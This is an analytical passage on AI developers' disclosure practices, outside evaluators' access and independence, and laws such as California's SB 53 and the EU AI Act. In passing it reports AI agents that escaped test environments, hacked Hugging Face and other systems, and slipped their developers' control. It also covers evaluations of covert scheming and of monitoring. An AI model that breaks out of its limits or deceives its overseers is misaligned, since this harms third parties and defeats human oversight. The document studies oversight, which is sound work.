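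### When safety is a cover for commercial secrecy

Critics suspect that AI companies call information dangerous when they really want to keep it from competitors. Outsiders can rarely disprove a company's claim that information is dangerous, because they would need to see the information to check. Bostrom distinguishes an "enemy hazard," which strengthens someone who threatens us, from an "intellectual property hazard," which weakens a company's competitive position. Developers often give both reasons for withholding information, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, without saying which reason applies to which detail.

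It is reasonable to doubt that the risk of misuse explains much of what developers withhold. Knowing how much electricity training consumed or how many questions a test contained would not help a criminal. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 because it was worried about misuse, but it still published a list of the 1,000 websites that contributed most to the training data. It evidently did not think that list was dangerous, although Google later cited attackers as a reason for withholding such details.

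Three questions help to separate real misuse risks from convenient ones.

Withholding a fact protects little if a competitor's system card or a textbook already contains it. Bostrom's point about attention is a partial exception, because a developer that gathers scattered facts into a convenient guide could still help an attacker. This exception applies to a collection of dangerous techniques, but hardly to a sentence about how a filter works in general.

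A developer that withholds details to prevent misuse may still be able to publish a harmless summary. Anthropic and OpenAI did this for the cryptographic flaws, and developers can usually do it for a test by reporting the result without the questions. A developer that withholds even the fact that it ran a test needs a reason other than preventing misuse.

If the danger comes from publishing information, a developer should still be able to share it with a trusted recipient that has good security. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving the sensitive details of a test to an independent body. A developer that refuses to share the information with anyone, including government and outside evaluators, probably has reasons besides protecting the public.

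Sharing a secret with an evaluator does not prove that the secret is dangerous, because companies also share commercial secrets under confidentiality agreements. Refusing a particular evaluator does not prove bad faith either. Solaiman and colleagues noted that each additional partner made GPT-2 more likely to leak, so a developer might reasonably show a sensitive test to one government institute and refuse twenty universities.

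## Can outside evaluators check a developer without exposing its secrets?

A developer with a good reason not to publish its evidence can still show it to an organisation it trusts. In a confidential review, an outside evaluator agrees to protect the details, examines the evidence and publishes a conclusion. The public learns whether the evidence supports the developer's claims, and the published conclusion reveals little that rivals or criminals could use.

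Financial auditors work in much the same way. They read a company's contracts and bank records, then give shareholders an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. But law and professional standards specify what auditors must check. AI has no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company may see or must report, as Stanciuc noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

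Because readers cannot see the evidence, they depend on the evaluator's independence. Suppose one model in five is unsafe and an evaluator approves every safe model. If it also approves 10% of the unsafe ones by mistake, about 2% of the models it approves are unsafe. If pressure from developers raises that 10% to 60%, the share rises to 13%, though the published approvals would look the same.

### What each level of access allows

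Evaluators can get four broad levels of access. The table applies them to Tern, the invented language model.

| Access | What the evaluator can establish | What it still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether Tern's published scores hold up, and how often its safeguards fail in ordinary use | What Tern could do without safeguards |
| Deeper access to the model, such as versions without safeguards, earlier versions and the full reasoning text | What a criminal could do after getting past the filter, and whether Tern recognises tests | That these versions match the one on sale |
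| Internal documents, such as test records and the full risk report | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion | That the documents are accurate and complete |
| Staff working inside the company, known as embedded evaluators | Whether the documents leave anything out, and whether employees follow the company's own rules | Anything the company keeps from the evaluator's staff |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). A competitor has the skills for this work but is the organisation a developer would least want to show its training methods. SecureBio had deeper access when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, because it could compare variants with and without the programs that screen conversations.

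In August 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Their researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand of the agents' logs, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

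An evaluator's findings can depend on who selects such logs. If 1% of Tern's logs show misbehaviour, an evaluator who picks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. If Tern's maker picks the 300, the evaluator could read every line and find none. Much of the value of working inside a company is that evaluators can choose their own samples.

### METR's reviews of two risk reports

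Anthropic writes risk reports in which it uses its tests and internal records to argue that the danger from its models is low. In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed two of these arguments about Claude Opus 4.6. The first concerned sabotage, in which a model secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve, for example by hiding a flaw in code it writes for them.

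Anthropic gave METR its unredacted sabotage risk report and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) first summarizes the company's case and the redactions made for the public version, then assesses whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is careful. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

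Readers of the public report cannot see what Anthropic removed, but they can learn from the review that an outsider has read the full text and what that outsider thinks of the redactions. This is more informative than a redacted document alone, where a redaction could hide either a training secret or an embarrassing result.

Anthropic also changed the report during the process. METR (2026) published one review of the version dated 11 February and another of the version it received on 3 March, each with an appendix on how the two differ. It recommends the first review because it covers the report as originally received. If METR had published only the second, readers could have thought that Anthropic's later corrections were in the report from the start.

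METR could not be sure what the company would publish, but it expected the public version to be similar in content to the March document. It promised to update its review if further changes materially affected its opinion.

METR was more critical of the second argument, which Anthropic made in a section of its February 2026 risk report. The company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

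METR was judging the argument for the claim, which can be weak even if the claim is true, so its finding does not mean that the risk was high. But a developer is unlikely to publish such a finding about itself, and METR reached it partly from material that the public has not seen. METR again published an original and an updated review and recommended the original.

The reviews depended heavily on Anthropic's honesty. After an earlier review, of a risk report on Claude Opus 4, METR acknowledged that it had assumed good faith for many of the company's claims. It thought its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. Reading more documents does not fully solve this problem, since the company supplies them all.

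### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stronger arrangement in which outside evaluators would work permanently inside AI companies, with access similar to that of employees. They would be free to publish important findings about risks, incidents and internal practices "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would also take in evaluators with employee-level access. In a document ten days later, OpenAI endorsed editorial independence for them but added that it needed to protect confidential information and intellectual property.

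Outside experts wanted firmer terms. A letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, set conditions for embedding evaluators in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff are to attack the newest models in red-teaming exercises, test the safeguards and assess alignment, or how far a model acts as its developer intends. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

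### The dispute over publication

Less than a month later, on 13 October, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that both developers had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources, unnamed people who knew about the talks, said the companies feared that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

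The companies and evaluators discussed two precautions. One was to have the developer's employees observe the evaluators at work. This might prevent theft, but an engineer is less likely to admit a problem to an evaluator if a colleague from head office is listening. The other was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make it harder to compare developers, and a small evaluator limited to one client would depend on it more.

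*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies were still asking for strict control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it kept a right to review and approve reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It removed confidential details, and evaluators could tell readers when it had made substantial cuts.

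Anthropic's exception is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new evaluator may well make mistakes, but the company could point them out in comments or publish a reply without having the power to block the report. The exception could cover Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, because it is new to this role.

Press accounts contradict each other about the contract terms that Reuters saw. Radar Digital reports that some contracts already forbid evaluators from disclosing confidential information without the company's permission, while Stan describes a contract that allows such disclosure. Radar Digital's account is more plausible, because a company worried about leaks would have little reason to sign a contract that allowed them.

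On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish all the evidence itself, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

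Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace but can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This makes the evaluators less independent than they would be if Anthropic had no editorial control. Their independence suffers more if Anthropic removes a finding than if it removes only the computing power figure that supports it.

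### OpenAI's agreements of November

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because they give access to selected material rather than the access an employee has. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

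One of the four, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI wants it to assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for such behaviour.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
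- The company could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

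Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring program was switched off for a week, Apollo could check the program's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or speak carelessly. But it protects the company most where there are no written records. The right to report a refusal helps, because readers can at least see that something is missing. Without it, they could not tell an evaluator that found nothing from one that could not publish what it found.

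METR's agreement covers OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. METR can sample versions of the model from different points in the run and read the monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within that run but does not have free access to the whole company. It plans a second assessment of the programs that monitor models for misbehaviour. METR also has staff inside Anthropic, so a ban on working at two companies at once would have to apply to individual employees, rather than to METR as a whole, for both projects to continue.

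Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check. The fourth partner is Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI behaviour.

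If Apollo's team started when OpenAI signed the agreement, its four months will end in mid-March 2027. The team's reports will then show how many redactions OpenAI asks for in practice.

### When the secret is also the evidence

Evaluators can usually publish a test result without the dangerous details, but for some questions about training, it is much harder to publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets behind it. Information that a developer considers important intellectual property can also be evidence of a model's risk. This overlap has led to arguments and redactions, according to a person who told Reuters about past dealings with the companies.

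Apollo's first claim shows why. To judge whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people, an evaluator needs to see the rules the developer used to reward its answers, which are among the methods a rival would most like to copy. Quoting a faulty rule in a report might reveal part of the developer's method, but if the rule is left out, readers have to take the finding on trust.

The evaluator can often describe the fault in more general terms. It might write that one rule gave the model credit for finishing a task even if the model had hidden an error, and that the rule affected between 5% and 10% of the training tasks. Other safety researchers could learn from this, and a competitor would still not have the rule itself. Saying only that METR or Apollo "identified concerns" would be far less useful and, in most cases, would protect the secret no better.

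A company's comments can also change a report without removing any facts. METR and Redwood acknowledged that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report about the Hugging Face incident after OpenAI commented on it. They said they had left out no information relevant to their conclusions, apart from the exclusions they identified in the text. They also praised the access OpenAI gave them.

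Some of those changes may have corrected errors or made the report easier to read. But unlike a marked redaction, a softened sentence is invisible to readers. Evaluators could deal with this by publishing the company's comments, or by keeping the draft they wrote before receiving them and letting a third party compare it with the final report.

An arbiter, such as a lawyer or retired judge bound to secrecy, could also settle disputes about redactions. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can object to a passage because it is confidential but not because it is unfavourable, and one passage can be both. The arbiter could read the passage and decide whether a less revealing version would support the same finding. Similarly, judges sometimes read disputed documents in private before deciding whether the other side may see them.

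### Who pays the evaluator, and who chooses it

Anthropic's own conditions for independence require that evaluators not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not clearly meet these conditions. Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work, and Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. With annual revenue of around $70 billion, Accenture can afford to lose one client, but it has a commercial interest in the reputation of a product its own business relies on.

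Stanciuc reports that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or government, and that the company is paying because neither source exists yet. Its candour is welcome but does not remove the conflict of interest.

An evaluator that also sells other services to a developer may have a conflict of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from the energy company Enron for consulting and other services than for auditing its accounts. Enron collapsed the following year after an accounting fraud. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, but no such rule applies to AI evaluators.

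The best evidence that it matters how auditors are paid comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors at random to about half of the factories in their sample, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

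The experiment supports pooled funding, but Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so the effect of the funding alone is unknown. Repeating a pollution measurement is much easier than checking a judgement about whether a risk report supports its conclusion. A pooled fund for AI would probably also need a second evaluator to review the same evidence.

A developer that chooses its evaluator can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a danger, independently of one another. If the developer can consult all five and publish only the report it prefers, it has an 83% chance of getting at least one that misses the danger. Announcing the evaluator before the review starts, and publishing the result whatever it is, would prevent this. Assigning evaluators at random would also stop developers from choosing one with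 a reputation for leniency.

Access to future models can be more valuable to a small non-profit than a fee, so an evaluator may worry that a company will not invite it back if it publishes a harsh report. METR's experience is mildly encouraging, since Anthropic gave it much greater access five months after METR published its criticism of the February risk report. However, this is one case, and Anthropic had just publicly promised to accept independent scrutiny. METR is also one of the best-known evaluators, and a less prominent group would be easier to drop.

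Evaluators who are independent of developers can still be suspected of bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much money into AI safety. The critics suspect that these evaluators are biased by their beliefs, which could lead them to exaggerate dangers rather than hide them. Funding rules would do little to address this, while published methods and evaluators with different backgrounds would help more.

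The science of testing is also uncertain. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the state of testing and the field's independence. Even an honest evaluator with complete access can be wrong if its tests do not predict how the model will behave. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's study of the staged release of GPT-2 and is now policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

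### Government testers

A government institute can avoid several of these problems. Taxpayers fund it, it does not compete with developers, and its staff can handle classified information about weapons. The American government signed its first agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 (Reuters, *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing*, 2024). Singapore's government also signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on AI safety and model evaluation in October 2026 (Constantin, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, 2026).

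Much of this testing is voluntary, so developers can refuse it. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The American government had asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute but dropped the request by 12 October, as Linford (2026) explains in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*. An institute can therefore lose access to models because of relations between governments, even if it protects developers' secrets well.

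Domestic politics can also affect an institute. The American testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This would make a favourable judgement on a politically connected company harder to trust, although it does not show that anyone changed a test result.

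The public may not learn how the government tests models, either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to give key documents on the government's voluntary testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them. Organisations on the left and the right had already asked the government to publish the framework.

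The government could probably outline which models it tests, and what happens when one fails, without helping an attacker. If it withholds both the evidence and the standard it applied, the public cannot tell what an approval means.

### Common rules for evaluators

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a shared standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The talks followed a July essay by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Hassabis proposed an American-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it regulates.

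Such a body could collect fees from every developer and assign evaluators itself, so that no developer would choose or directly pay its own evaluators. It could also accredit evaluators, and withdraw accreditation from any that leaked secrets or concealed findings. That would give developers some protection against leaks without letting them approve reports. But if the largest developers controlled the body's budget and board, they would together regain much of the influence each had given up.

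Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, including a requirement that evaluators publish a policy on how they disclose vulnerabilities. Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce warns the developer before the public about a security flaw that criminals could soon exploit and the developer can fix, much as software researchers do. The policy puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category, and Transluce reserves the freedom to publish research that puts pressure on developers to fix them.

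## What changes when disclosure becomes a legal duty?

Outside evaluators work inside AI companies by invitation, and a company that publishes system cards voluntarily can stop. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require some disclosure. The table compares the Californian and European rules with Singapore's voluntary label.

| | Singapore's label | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
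|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | Any developer that chooses to | Developers of the largest models, with most duties for those that earn over $500 million a year | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most powerful |
| What they disclose | Seven items about the model | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents | Technical documents and a training-data summary, plus risk reports and serious incidents for the most powerful |
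| Who receives it | The public | The public and the state's emergency office | The regulator, deployers and the public |
| What they may withhold | Whatever they choose | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much from the public, very little from the regulator |
| Who can check | Anyone able to test the model | The attorney general, by going to court | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test models |

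### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, over 300 times as many as GPT-3. Developers rarely publish this figure, so outsiders have to estimate which models the law covers. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that only three models exceeded the threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5).

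Suppose Tern's maker earns $2 billion a year and is preparing a version of Tern above the threshold. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires it to publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects the model's weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company decides what the framework says but must then follow it. It must also review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text with a justification within 30 days.

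By the day it releases the model, the company must also publish a transparency report. Every developer above the computing threshold must list basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A company with more than $500 million in revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A company can publish the required information in a system card instead of a separate report.

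Some information goes only to the state. About every three months, Tern's maker would send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It would also have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law counts four kinds of incident:

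- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

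A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, note that earlier drafts set a much lower threshold for reporting incidents and one would have required outside audits.

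SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A large developer that breaks any of these rules, including its own framework, can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have some of the same duties, but the act sets no fine for them. Employees who work on serious risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. Their reports matter because the state has few other ways to learn what happens inside a company.

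These rules do little to help the clinic or the housing office choose a model. SB 53 requires some of the information on Singapore's label, such as intended uses, but nothing about infrastructure or how the company protects users' data. It leaves training data to AB 2013. Tern's maker would not have to disclose how often Tern invents references, because invented references do not count as a catastrophic risk.

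Developers can also still dispute which models need a report. The law requires one for a "substantially modified" version of a model, but the developer's own framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI could therefore argue that its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking covers GPT-5.4 Pro.

### What a company may remove from a published document

SB 53 allows a developer to redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

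For example, Tern's maker could write that it had removed two paragraphs on the rules of its biology filter because they would help people evade it. A reader would then know that the missing text concerns a safeguard and could ask whether the explanation makes sense. The reader would learn much less from a black bar marked "confidential", which probably would not meet the requirement.

The weakness is that nobody has to read the full text. The company keeps it but does not have to send it to the state, so an unjustified redaction may go unnoticed unless the attorney general investigates or an employee complains. METR read Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report only because the company agreed to share it. New York's legislature originally wanted to let state officials demand unredacted documents, according to *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a guide by the law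 firm ZwillGen written before New York amended its bill.

ZwillGen warns companies against excessive redaction and points out that misleading disclosures can now make them liable. Redaction can itself make a disclosure misleading. If Tern's maker published nine reassuring test results and removed a tenth, alarming one as a trade secret, the report could be misleading even if every remaining sentence were true.

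The public cannot see the confidential reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual summary of incidents without naming companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have little incentive to mislead the state in their reports on internal use, because their published frameworks leave a written record that could later expose them. That record deters lying only if the truth is likely to come out eventually, and the paper concedes that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider can check.

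### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 and has the same thresholds. According to CSIS, it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, but does not protect whistleblowers. Its sponsors dropped a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition.

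Illinois kept that requirement. Its law, SB 315, requires large developers to have an outside organisation audit them, so Illinois is the only one of the three states where someone other than the company must routinely examine the evidence. The auditors could still face the same conflicts of interest as embedded evaluators, particularly if developers choose and pay them.

### What the European Union requires

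In the EU, what a developer must disclose depends on who receives it. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents for the regulator on topics such as training methods, computing power and energy use. They must give deployers fewer facts, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, size and technical limits, and the type and origin of its training data. The public gets the training-data summary. Developers of open-source models do not have to prepare the documents for regulators and deployers unless the model is among the most powerful.

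This is the closest any of these laws comes to tiered disclosure. A bank that builds on Tern can ask Tern's maker for unpublished facts, such as the model's size. But the Act protects trade secrets here too, so the maker may give only a general answer.

Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have four further duties: evaluating the models, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. Epoch AI's list had about 15 models between this threshold and California's higher one, so the stricter European rules cover several times as many models as California's. The Commission can also extend these duties to smaller models that it considers dangerous.

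The Act describes these duties only broadly. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Companies that do not sign it, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show compliance by other means. Signatories send their safety frameworks and a risk report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They can redact these documents only where national security law requires it. They publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce a risk.

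California law therefore gives the public more of a company's safety framework than European law guarantees, but the European regulator automatically receives text that California law lets the company keep in its own files. The European approach is better for checking whether a redaction was justified, if the AI Office has enough skilled staff to read what it receives.

The Code also defines a serious incident more broadly. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

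Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Reuters (December 2026) cited a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

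The case may depend on when the duties begin. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a developer may not have to report to the EU when a model causes damage before it goes on sale. California's law expressly covers internal use, but its incident threshold is so high that this has made little difference so far.

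### A federal framework that few people have read

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which the American government tests some AI models before release, and they finished it by 1 August. They then showed it to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

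More than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. A company that knows what reviewers will look for can run the right tests while training a model. A competitor that doesn't know may have to start testing after submitting its model, and release the model weeks later.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) described it in *The Many Open Questions* as a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a participating company could still share its model with other governments.

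Publishing the exact test questions might help developers train their models to pass, but this is a poor reason to withhold the whole framework, because the companies that would gain most from gaming the tests have already seen it.

The federal government could also weaken the state laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

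### The first year of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without the special safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported.

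In September the group alleged at least three further violations. In May, OpenAI had published a new document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it promises to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied.

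OpenAI had rated Astra's cyber abilities "critical" under its older Preparedness Framework, so readers did have a warning about hacking. But the older framework has no category for loss of control, where the missing tier would have been most informative. The accusation looks plausible because SB 53 requires a company to summarize the assessments it makes under its framework. It is still unproven, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as violating one's own framework "remains legally unclear".

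SB 53's incident-reporting rules failed their first serious test. In July, OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, but California said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). An attack that injures nobody meets the threshold only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage or involves the specific kind of deception on the state's list.

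The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI revealed the attack itself and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. The public therefore learned more from voluntary disclosure than from the law. But voluntary disclosure may have worked only because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and OpenAI could hardly have hidden it. Attorneys general from 15 states soon demanded more information, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

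California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and putting the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but does not mention SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

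The lawsuit also contains a dispute over redaction. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is true, even an attorney general with a formal demand could not easily get the full text. SB 53's rules on explaining redactions cover only documents a company publishes, so they do not help here.

The state might learn little even from a reported incident. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. For an attack by hundreds of agents, that evidence would include the logs of what each agent did, and a company could delete them before anyone asked for them.

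*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most detailed study of how to carry out SB 53. It describes a law that relies on companies to design their own safety practices and on government to check them. The report calls the law a critical first step and recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it receives reports of enough serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It is a guide for officials and does not measure how well companies have complied. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state's emergency office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

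### Whether compulsory disclosure works better

The best argument for a legal duty is that it stops candour from putting a company at a disadvantage. Without one, a company that admits a risk while its competitors say nothing may look more dangerous than they do, which may help explain why so few companies in the transparency index published risk tests. When every large developer has to summarise its results, a company no longer stands out for admitting a risk, and it may break the law by saying nothing.

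A legal duty to disclose should also make models easier to compare, but SB 53 does this poorly. Readers can check whether two companies assessed whether their models could help with biological weapons, but they cannot tell which model is safer because each company chooses its own tests and decides what result counts as dangerous.

This freedom also makes box-ticking easy, because a company with a weak framework can publish it, follow it faithfully and obey the law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks between 8% and 34%. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair defence of leaving the choice of tests open, but a weaker defence of letting companies decide what result would be unacceptable.

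A $1 million fine is too small to matter much on its own, since it is only 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $2 billion a year. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break a disclosure law if obeying it would expose the company to larger copyright or privacy claims. In the earlier example, naming the 100,000 books raised the developer's expected costs by $120 million, far more than a Californian fine would. The European limit of 3% of turnover is a more serious deterrent for the largest companies.

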